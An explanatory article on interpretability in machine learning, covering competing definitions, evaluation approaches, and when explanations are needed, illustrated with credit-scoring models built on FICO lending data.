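# Interpretability in machine learning: what it means and how to evaluate it

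## Models, explanations and the question raised in 2017

In machine learning, interpretability is the ability to explain a system or present it in terms a human can understand. This definition comes from *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017). Machine-learning models help banks decide who gets credit and help doctors make diagnoses, but many are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Researchers have therefore built many tools to show people what a model is doing. Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, but little agreement on what the word meant or how to check whether a model was interpretable.

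### A model that predicts repayment

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, released anonymised records of real applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's home. It also ran a public contest in explaining predictions made from them. The data contain 10,459 applications with 23 features each, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). A feature is one item of input, such as the number of months since the applicant last missed a payment, the share of the credit limit in use, or the "external risk estimate", a summary score from an outside source, where higher means safer. Each record also shows whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind in the first 24 months, which is the outcome to predict. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that 52.2% of the outcomes were bad, so a program that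 always predicted "bad" would be right about 52% of the time.

A model here is a function $f$ that takes an applicant's features $x$ and returns a number $f(x)$, the probability that the applicant will have trouble repaying. The lender picks a threshold that turns this number into a yes or a no. Training adjusts the quantities inside $f$ until its outputs fit the outcomes of past loans. A flexible model can memorise those loans, so its accuracy should be measured on applicants not used in training. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, did this by splitting the FICO data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until they had tested on each part once.

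The 29 models and variants they compared had similar accuracy, between 67.4% and 73.8%. Logistic regression, which long predates modern machine learning, got 73.1% right when each feature was split into yes-or-no steps. A single decision tree got 71.2%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and a random forest, in which many trees vote, 69.7%. A points-based model that Chen and colleagues had designed for people to read scored highest.

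*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to understand, or if its owner keeps the formula secret. The forest and the neural network are black boxes because of their size. A commercial credit score is a black box because its formula is secret, though the formula might be quite simple. FICO, for example, publishes the broad weights (35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, and so on) but not the calculation.

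### What an explanation can look like

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. To get a probability, one passes the total through a function $\sigma$ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{risk}(x) = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{23}x_{23}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A model is sparse if most of its weights are zero, so that only a few features count. Chen and colleagues built their points-based model from small sparse pieces, and the points can be added up by hand. One piece uses only the external risk estimate, divided into ranges. An estimate below 64 adds about 1.80 points to the applicant's risk total, one from 64 to 70 adds 1.02, one from 71 to 75 adds 0.27, and one of 76 or more subtracts points.

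A decision set is a list of if-then rules. Researchers at IBM won the FICO contest with just two, which Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, print in full. In plain words, the model predicts repayment in these cases:

- The applicant has at least 23 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and no more than 63% of their revolving credit in use.
- The applicant has at most 22 such accounts, an estimate of at least 76, and no more than 78% in use.

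Everyone else counts as a bad risk. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two rules were right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Chen and colleagues still thought the rules were too simple for lending. The rules ignore how often an applicant has missed payments and how long their accounts have been open, and they return only a yes or no, where a loan officer would want a probability.

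A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The IBM rules can be converted into a small tree. Its first question is whether the applicant has at least 23 accounts in good standing. On both branches, the next question is about the external estimate and, if that is high enough, a third is about the credit in use. The tree has five questions in all, and no applicant faces more than three. The tree and the rules give identical predictions for every possible applicant, but a reader might well find one easier to use.

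A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its part in a single prediction. SHAP, probably the most widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Its scores add up to the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.52 and one applicant's is 0.80. SHAP might assign +0.20 to a poor external estimate, +0.12 to heavy use of credit, and −0.04 to a long credit history, with the scores of the other twenty features adding up to zero.

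A counterfactual describes a change to the applicant's data that would have changed the outcome. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, states the search as a small optimisation problem. Given the applicant $x$, a desired outcome $c$ and some measure of distance $d$, find the $x'$ that solves

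$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = c$$

Russell ran such a search on the FICO data, and some results were much more useful than others. One rejected applicant would have passed with an external estimate of 72 in place of a missing value, which identifies a gap in the paperwork. Another would have passed if their accounts had been 298 months old on average instead of 78. This describes the model correctly but is poor advice, since the applicant would have to wait about eighteen years to follow it.

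Of the forms of explanation, citing a similar past case is closest to how people argue from precedent. Chen and colleagues' tool displays the five earlier applicants who share the most feature steps with the current one. In their example, the model predicted that the applicant and all five earlier applicants would have trouble repaying. Four of the five did fall behind, and one repaid. A loan officer can therefore see how well the model predicted outcomes for similar applicants, which the other forms do not show.

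### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The two IBM rules are the entire model, so a person who has read them has read the whole calculation. This makes the model inherently interpretable, as are short scorecards and small decision trees. A post-hoc explanation is produced separately, after training, for a model that remains unreadable. SHAP scores and counterfactuals are usually explanations of this kind. Many post-hoc methods only need to feed inputs to the model and record its outputs, so Christoph Molnar calls them model-agnostic in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*.

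An explanation can look just like a model. Chen and colleagues also generate rules, for example that all 700 people in the data with an external estimate of 63 or less and at least 73% of their credit in use received a high-risk prediction. This looks like an IBM rule, but it summarises a pattern in the outputs of a different, larger model, which made those 700 predictions by adding up points across many features.

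Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, match the two kinds to people in a bank. A loan officer checking a recommendation is likely to want similar past cases, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. An executive wants assurance about the model overall, perhaps from a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the complicated one.

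Researchers have long disputed whether to explain a black box when a readable model might do the job. Rudin and colleagues argued in 2021 that most methods reach about the same accuracy on tabular data, where every column means something by itself, so choosing a readable model often sacrifices no accuracy. The FICO results fit that claim, though Chen and colleagues note that most contestants still built black boxes and then explained them. Rudin and colleagues conceded that neural networks had the advantage for images, sound and text, but held that networks designed to be interpretable could perform as well as other networks. Explaining a black box may also suit a lender that does not want to replace its existing system.

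People read more into post-hoc explanations than is there. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency customer who is praised for using little credit ("the lower the better") and also warned that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. Both messages may reflect the score correctly, but the customer still does not know whether to open another account. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would get the loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older will not matter. The counterfactual establishes the model's decision only for a single point, so neither assumption follows from it, and either can fail with a complicated model. In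 the paper's example from German credit data, the model was only a decision tree, yet the advice to build up savings held only as long as the applicant did not open a checking account.

### Two habits of evaluation

Many things are offered as explanations, and somebody has to judge which of them work. Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper was about how researchers were doing that. They posted it online in February 2017, then posted a second version on 2 March with the title later papers often cite, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In 2018 they published a revised version as a book chapter, which keeps the main parts: a definition of interpretability, an account of when it is needed, and a classification of ways to evaluate it.

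Doshi-Velez and Kim saw researchers falling back on two habits. One was to argue that if a system helped people in some application, or in a simplified version of it, then it must somehow be interpretable. A bank would be reasoning this way if it gave its loan officers a new tool, saw fewer bad loans and concluded that the tool was interpretable. But the officers might have done just as well with the prediction alone, and a result from one bank gives little idea of what would happen with other users or another task.

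The other habit was to declare a class of models interpretable, sparse linear models or rule lists for example, and then present an algorithm that finds the best model within the class. Rudin and colleagues give the general form of such work:

$$\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) \; + \; C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

The first term measures the errors of $f$ on the $n$ training records $z_i$. The penalty might be the number of conditions in a set of loan rules, and the constant $C$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter set. Solving this can be hard, and a good solution is a technical achievement. But the formula doesn't measure human understanding directly, so whether the solution is interpretable depends on how well the penalty tracks what people understand. Rudin and colleagues warn that a solution may still not be interpretable enough to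 use. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) is less cautious and uses the size of an explanation as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for its interpretability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that both habits rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this notion had some value. Short rules do look more understandable to people than a neural network, and people are the right judges. But the notion is less helpful for choosing between two plausible models. Suppose one loan model uses four features, and another compares each applicant with four prototypes, which are typical past borrowers chosen to represent the rest. Both have a sparsity of four. Each prototype has 23 values, so the second model could also be counted as having 92 items, yet a loan officer may take in a typical borrower at a glance. Counting therefore cannot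 settle which model is easier to understand, whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a rejected applicant and a bank's compliance department need the same thing.

Researchers still rarely test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They examined the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. The true share is surely higher, because a paper can report a user study without using one of those phrases in its abstract. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found user tests in one paper out of five. Some of the 128 studies only asked participants whether they thought the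 method was explainable, yes or no, and so still relied on the standard of "you'll know it when you see it".

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three kinds of test by how close each comes to real users doing real work. They wanted researchers to state which kind they had run and to claim no more than it could support.

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | On what task | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
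| Application-grounded | The intended users, such as loan officers | The real task, or a shortened part of it | High: experts' time and pay, and careful experimental design |
| Human-grounded | People in general, often without expertise | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Moderate: participants are cheaper and easier to find, but studies still take time and ethical approval |
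| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Scoring the explanation by a formal measure, such as the number of rules | Low: computation only, provided that earlier studies with people support the measure |

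## What it means to call a model interpretable

### The 2017 definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They adapted the definition from Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret" and added "to a human".

The definition covers both readable models and explanations added afterwards, and it refers to a person, which the formula with the penalty term did not. But it is hard to use as a test. Suppose a bank prints out every weight in an eight-layer neural network. Each step of the calculation is simple arithmetic that any loan officer can follow. Most people would say the bank has not presented the network in understandable terms, but the definition gives them no grounds for this because it defines neither "explain" nor "understandable".

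Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and they listed some candidates from philosophy and psychology, such as a logical proof or an account of a mechanism. The choice among these makes a large difference. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, applied four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to neural networks and concluded that networks are already explainable. For example, if an explanation is a deduction from laws and facts, then a very long deduction is still an explanation, even if it is harder to understand. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, the bank's printout might well be an explanation, and a good summary of it would be an interpretation.

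Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, found this distinction between "explainable" and "interpretable" rather arbitrary. Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable are usually trying to understand the network, not to simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two terms as synonyms and define both through understanding, which is harder to define and still needs a definition.

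The definition also makes interpretability relative to a person without saying which person. A loan officer can understand the two IBM rules at a glance, but an applicant who does not know what revolving credit is cannot.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed deriving working definitions of interpretability from data. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might show how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could then use statistics to search the table for hidden factors that explain why certain methods suit certain tasks. One factor might be how much time the user has.

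This plan avoids circularity because a researcher can count correct diagnoses without first defining interpretability. But the cells record usefulness, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had themselves objected to inferring interpretability from usefulness. A tool might help doctors only because it makes them look at a patient twice. Filling the table would also be expensive, as Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted, because each cell needs a study in a real application.

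### Transparency and its hard cases

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) noted that many papers called their models interpretable without arguing for it. He concluded that the term was ill-defined and that people used it for several distinct ideas. Some concern transparency, meaning how the model works, and others concern post-hoc interpretability, meaning what information people can get from it besides its prediction. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts, or to the algorithm that trains it.

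Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. Linear models are often considered transparent in this way, but whether they are depends on their size. A linear model with 5,000 features takes 5,000 multiplications per prediction. A neural network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output takes fifteen, plus some additions and a simple function at each unit. A person could do that on paper in a few minutes, so the network is more transparent by this standard. Lipton concludes that a model is not interpretable merely because it is a linear model, rule list or decision tree.

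A person can simulate a model without understanding its output. Someone who has worked through the fifteen multiplications has the right answer but may not know why it came out high. In the linear model, an extra missed payment adds the same amount to every applicant's total, so one can at least say what any single feature does. In the network, the effect of a missed payment can depend on everything else in the record.

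A rejected loan applicant may only need to follow how a decision tree reached one prediction, but a compliance department needs to understand the whole tree. A tree with five nodes has two questions and three possible outcomes, so a reader can keep all of it in mind. A tree with about 5,000 nodes has some 2,500 questions, but if it is well balanced, each applicant faces at most twelve, and a loan officer could check any one decision in a minute or two. To find out whether a long credit history ever counts against an applicant, the officer might have to read all 2,500. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

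Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree's test of whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150 meets this standard. An anonymous feature does not, and a feature engineered from a dozen others may not. The IBM rules are less decomposable than simulatable, because both rely on the external risk estimate, which comes with no explanation of how its supplier calculated it.

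The blog post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* extends the point about labels by replacing every label in a small, readable causal model with a random string. The mathematics stays the same, and a person could still compute every output, but the model looks much less interpretable. The post concludes that interpretability is the connection between the quantities inside a model and things in the outside world.

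Clear labels are no guarantee either. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk that includes a weight for vaccination. This weight can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that older people catch flu more often and are also more likely to get vaccinated:

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
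|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

If vaccination is the only feature, its weight will be positive, because flu is more common among the vaccinated. Once the model includes age, the weight becomes negative, because in both age groups the vaccinated have half the risk of the unvaccinated. Both weights describe their own models correctly, but it would be a mistake to read the positive one as a fact about vaccines. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general point that an explanation in this field is about how a model works, which is different from how the world works.

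Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton noted in 2016 that deep learning had no such guarantee, and in 2022 Beisbart and Räz still wrote that computer scientists often did not understand why deep networks were so successful. By this standard, the linear model with 5,000 features is more transparent than the small network, the opposite of the result for simulatability. A proof of convergence helps engineers who have to retrain a model on new data, but it does not help a rejected applicant.

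A model can lack all three kinds of transparency and still have post-hoc interpretability. Lipton thinks this is the only sense in which people are interpretable. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, although nobody can trace what went on in the officer's brain. Post-hoc methods also let a bank keep its most accurate model, but the reasons they give may be convincing and wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions in a game and another learned to imitate human players' explanations. Nothing in this training ensured that the explanations matched the first model's decisions. Lipton also cites journalists and social scientists who found that people give misleading reasons too, and that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in college admissions often disguised discrimination.

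Lipton proposed that anyone making a claim about interpretability should choose a specific definition. They can demonstrate a claim about transparency directly, for instance by printing the model's rules. For a claim about a post-hoc method, they should say what the explanation is meant to achieve and provide evidence that it does.

### Behaviour, knowledge and readable models

Lipton's kinds of transparency are mostly properties of models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) focuses on how people behave. It treats interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can set or measure directly, much as psychologists think of intelligence. Designers can change things that influence it, such as the number of features or the screen layout, and researchers can observe its effects, such as whether people predict the model's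 output correctly or notice its mistakes.

This would explain why the number of features alone does not determine how interpretable a model is, since it is only one of the influences. But the view works best if the effects rise and fall together. In the team's experiments, people were better at predicting the outputs of a clear model with few features, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes. It is hard to say whether that model was more or less interpretable. It may be simpler to report each effect separately than to treat interpretability as a single property.

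In *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning as the "extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model" about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned (quoted in Beisbart and Räz). Murdoch and colleagues judge such work by three criteria: predictive accuracy, or how well the model fits the data; descriptive accuracy, or how well the explanation fits the model; and relevancy, or whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

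An analyst who wants to learn about borrowers needs both kinds of accuracy, because a bad model or a bad description would be misleading even if the other were perfect. There can be a trade-off between the two. The IBM rules are an exact description of their own model, but they are about two percentage points less accurate than the best model. A lender could instead use the best model and explain it with SHAP scores, but that description might be less accurate. Russell's advice to have accounts averaging 298 months old has high descriptive accuracy but low relevancy, at least for an applicant who needs the money this year. Only the audience can judge relevancy, however, so this criterion has the same problem as "understandable" in the 2017 definition.

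Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* separates interpretable models from explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition puts together. In Rudin's sense, a model is interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. An explanation is a second model built afterwards to account for a black box. A SHAP chart may therefore make a neural network more interpretable in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, but not in Rudin's.

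Rudin's main argument against explanations of black boxes is that they are either redundant or sometimes wrong. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, a bank could use the explanation instead. If it agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and a loan officer who sees only the explanation cannot tell which ones. This is a strong argument against surrogates, which are supposed to stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which describe a single input and can be exactly right about it.

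A preference for readable models also assumes that somebody knows how to build them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they accept that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. That may be starting to change. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) built language models under their own interpretability constraints, and these models performed as well as equivalent opaque ones.

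Researchers still use the word in different ways. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines it as the ability to understand a model's "structural and mechanistic" inner workings and how the model reaches its predictions. The definition also covers practical matters, such as whether the developers have released the code and described the training. A model could do well on all of these and still be far too large for anyone to simulate.

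### The argument for dropping the concept

With so many meanings in use, one option is to stop using the word. The philosopher Maya Krishnan went some way towards this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues in part that if "interpretable" means understandable, it is unclear whether a person is supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings of the algorithm, or the justification for the prediction. A person can understand one of these without understanding the others. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, relays Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and responds by describing how their neurons are firing. The description might be accurate, but it doesn't justify the answer. Krishnan also argues that as long as the concept is unclear, nobody can tell whether a technical feature such as sparsity would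 be a correct formal definition of it.

The rest of the argument would apply even if the concept were clear. It can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. In many cases, people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination.
2. They can say what these ends are without mentioning interpretability.
3. There are ways to achieve the ends that involve nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.
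4. To describe the lack of interpretability as the problem is to mistake one possible solution for the problem, which draws attention away from other solutions.
5. Therefore, where possible, people should discuss the ends themselves.

A bank worried that its loan model discriminates against women can compare approval and error rates for men and women with similar records, and change the model if it finds a gap. Nobody has to look inside the model to do this. Krishnan writes that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", so its conclusion is a recommendation about where to start.

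Beisbart and Räz call the conclusion "too quick". They suggest that interpretability might be valuable in itself, although they also point out that people usually seek to understand only things they find worth studying, and a loan model may not be one of them. Their better suggestion is that interpretability could be an all-purpose means, like money. People can describe their need for food or shelter without mentioning money, but it still makes sense to want money, partly because they don't know exactly what they will need it for. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations are that versatile.

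The best reply is probably an objection to the second premise that Doshi-Velez and Kim had already made. They thought that for many purposes nobody can write down a complete list of what could go wrong, though they agreed that researchers on fairness and privacy had formalised their criteria and made great progress without needing interpretability. The bank that compares men and women is testing for a kind of discrimination it has already thought of, whereas a person who reads the IBM rules sees every feature that affects the decision, including any that nobody would have thought to test. This reply works only where the list is incomplete. If a bank can state exactly what it wants and test for it, Krishnan's advice to go straight to the test still looks right.

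Defenders of interpretability can accept one practical consequence of Krishnan's argument, that they should compare their tools with the alternatives. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research that explains neural networks by analysing their internal computations, quotes Krishnan and calls for such comparisons wherever safety is at stake. The blog post *EIS II* goes further and treats interpretability tools as interchangeable with any other technique for evaluating or debugging a model, including a plain accuracy score. The tools have done badly in some comparisons. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features for people to name. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour.

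### A formal definition

Other researchers have responded to the confusion with mathematics. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complained that existing definitions do not tell anyone how to design an interpretable model. Their own definition has three ingredients. The model is a function $m$ from inputs to outputs. The user is another function, $h$, which represents how this person gets from a description to an answer. A translation $\tau$ puts the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to the user if, for every possible input $x$,

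$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

On the left-hand side, the model computes its output, and $\tau$ then translates it for the user. On the right-hand side, $\tau$ translates the input, and the user then works out the answer unaided. If both routes always give the same answer, the user can predict the model's output for every input. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance.

In their example, an unknown function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. The user supposes that the first input means "this is a one", the second means "this is red", and the output means "this is even". For the input (0, 0), the function returns 1, which translates as "even". The user can also translate the input itself as "not a one, not red" and conclude from this that the number is even, so the two routes agree. They would not agree under a bad translation. For example, the function returns 0 for the input (1,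 0). If $\tau$ described both (0, 0) and (1, 0) as "a one, not red", the user would draw the same conclusion from both and get one of them wrong.

Under this definition, interpretability is relative to a user, since changing $h$ can change whether a model is interpretable. Any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. Interpretability also comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for only some inputs.

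A complete check is therefore usually impossible. An image of only 100 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly say that this number of images is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, when it is far smaller.

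They get round this by finding a smaller set of variables that captures everything the output depends on. Under the IBM rules, for example, an applicant has 23 features, but the output depends on only three things: whether there are at least 23 accounts in good standing; whether the external estimate is below 70, from 70 to 75, or above 75; and whether the share of credit in use is at most 63%, above 63% but at most 78%, or above 78%. Leaving missing values aside, this makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 kinds of applicant. A loan officer who uses the same divisions and correctly predicts the model's output for all 18 kinds can predict it for every applicant.

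Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that being able to predict a model's output is essential to interpretability but not enough. An interpretable model should also discard information irrelevant to the task, use concepts in the same sense as the user, and belong to a class of models the user can reason about. They illustrate the last requirement with a function whose output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because if each input alone lifts the total from below the threshold to above it, both together lift it higher still, when it should fall back below. A researcher who can also add a correction for the case where both inputs are on can reproduce the function exactly, so it is interpretable to the researcher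 but not to the student.

A real student could just memorise the four cases. The example works because the paper assumes a particular class of models that each user can reason about. For actual loan officers, somebody would have to find out what that class is, most obviously by testing loan officers. The mathematics shows where information about people is needed but does not include that information, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's plan to get definitions from data is still needed.

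The textbook author Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will have one. Barbiero and colleagues reply that their definition is universal because the user appears in it as a variable. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which Barbiero and a larger group published in June 2026, concedes rather more to Murphy. It describes a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and sets out three premises for such a user:

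- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The concepts settle the output. If a model identifies an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

Other premises would produce another theory of interpretability, the paper notes, just as changing Euclid's postulates produces another geometry.

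Another formal approach lets each industry set its own criteria. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) defines an interpretable model as one that satisfies every constraint on a list drawn up by experts in the field. For loans, one constraint might be that predicted risk never goes down as missed payments go up. An advantage of this approach is that a computer can often check the constraints. But until someone shows that the constraints help people understand the model, a model that satisfies them is interpretable only by definition.

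### Definition by purpose and audience

Moshkovitz and colleagues would start with the purpose of an explanation, such as debugging, auditing, scientific insight or decision support, and with how people will use it. They ask anyone who proposes a new method to say what it explains and to whom, clearly enough that an experiment could disprove the claim. The claim does not have to be purely mathematical, especially where it involves human judgement.

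They give the counterfactual explanation as a good example because its objective is precise. A critic can check whether the proposed change alters the prediction and whether a smaller one would have been enough. Their bad example is research that extracts "human-understandable concepts" from models without defining what a concept is.

A precise definition of interpretability also has to include the explanation's purpose, because a counterfactual can be entirely faithful to a model and still require someone to change their age or race. A rejected applicant might need the smallest change they could make within a year. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision flips when only the applicant's race changes. Interpretability therefore needs a different definition for each user, even when the search method is the same, and success with one user is no evidence of success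 with the other.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research needs definitions now, even though people in deep learning found methods that worked long before they had a theory. Deep learning researchers could measure progress by how much predictions improved, but explainability research has no comparable measure. The results of a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues are consistent with this argument. About three quarters said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The survey is small, however, and may have attracted people who like explanations.

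## When an explanation is needed

Krishnan's advice to test directly for what one wants works only if somebody can say exactly what that is. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for interpretability in situations where nobody can specify this fully. They call the problem incompleteness, meaning a gap between the objective designers write down for a system and what people want from it.

### The argument from incompleteness

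Doshi-Velez and Kim make the argument briefly. Spelled out in steps, it runs:

1. People want some things from a system, such as safety or fairness, that nobody can write fully into its objective.
2. Training improves the system's score on the written objective, and testing measures that score. Neither deals with whatever the objective leaves out.
3. An explanation lets people see how the system arrives at its outputs, which makes the effects of those omissions visible.
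4. Therefore, where the objective is incomplete and mistakes matter, people need explanations.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one of several ways to make such gaps visible, so the premises show only that explanations are useful. To show that people need them, one would have to add the premise that no other method works as well.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, and Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate this with the location of a missile. An estimate that combines several sensors may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. Suppose one radar puts the missile 10.0 km away with a typical error of 0.3 km, and another puts it at 10.6 km with a typical error of 0.6 km. If the errors are independent, the usual method gives more weight to the more precise radar:

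$$\hat{d} = \frac{10.0/0.3^2 + 10.6/0.6^2}{1/0.3^2 + 1/0.6^2} \approx 10.12 \text{ km}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.3^2 + 1/0.6^2}} \approx 0.27 \text{ km}$$

The combined estimate is more precise than either reading, and a third radar would improve it further. If the designers also want to avoid dropping debris on a town but forgot to put this in the objective, the error of 0.27 km doesn't reflect that omission, and adding radars wouldn't reveal it.

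### Five kinds of gap

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which an objective is likely to be incomplete. One is when the goal is scientific understanding. An astronomer who wants to know how galaxies form can train a model to classify them and measure its accuracy, but nobody has a formula for how much knowledge the model provides.

Safety is hard to verify because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. The list is more incomplete for some safety goals than for others. An engineer may have a specific list of sensor readings that might make a self-driving car leave the road by 10 cm, and can test each one. There is generally no such list for making the car safe in cities.

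In ethics, people's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A bank can forbid its model to use certain characteristics and still end up with a bias that nobody considered. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The embeddings contained a gender bias that nobody intended and that researchers noticed only afterwards.

An objective can also be a proxy for the real goal, a mismatch Lipton had also discussed. A clinical system might choose drugs by how well they control cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking them. Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 50% in those who take it, but only 40% of patients do, while drug B lowers it by 30% and 90% take it. Averaged over all patients, drug A lowers cholesterol by 20% and drug B by 27%, but the system would recommend drug A.

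The last situation is a trade-off between objectives, such as privacy and the quality of predictions. It fits the argument least well, because both objectives may be fully specified. If a hospital doesn't know how much accuracy it would lose by adding privacy protection, it can train the model at several levels of protection and plot the results. It then has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and an explanation of the model won't settle that. An explanation might still help to show which patients would be worse off, for instance if the protected model misses rare diseases.

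### Two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanations were unnecessary in two cases. In the first, a system's errors have no significant consequences. In the second, people have studied the problem so well, and tested solutions so thoroughly in real use, that they trust the system's output even though it is sometimes wrong. Their examples of systems that need no explanation were ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

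Exempting a system because its errors are harmless requires knowing what those errors can do, and that knowledge can be incomplete. An ad server does no harm by showing someone the wrong shoes, but it does if it shows well-paid jobs mainly to men, which its operator may not have considered. The statistician Peng (2017) replied to Doshi-Velez and Kim in *When do we need interpretability?* that a lack of interpretability can be fine "until it's not". Film recommendations need no explanation as long as viewers like them, but when something goes wrong, engineers have to find out why before they can fix it. Peng expected the distinction between systems that need interpretability and those that don't to disappear over time.

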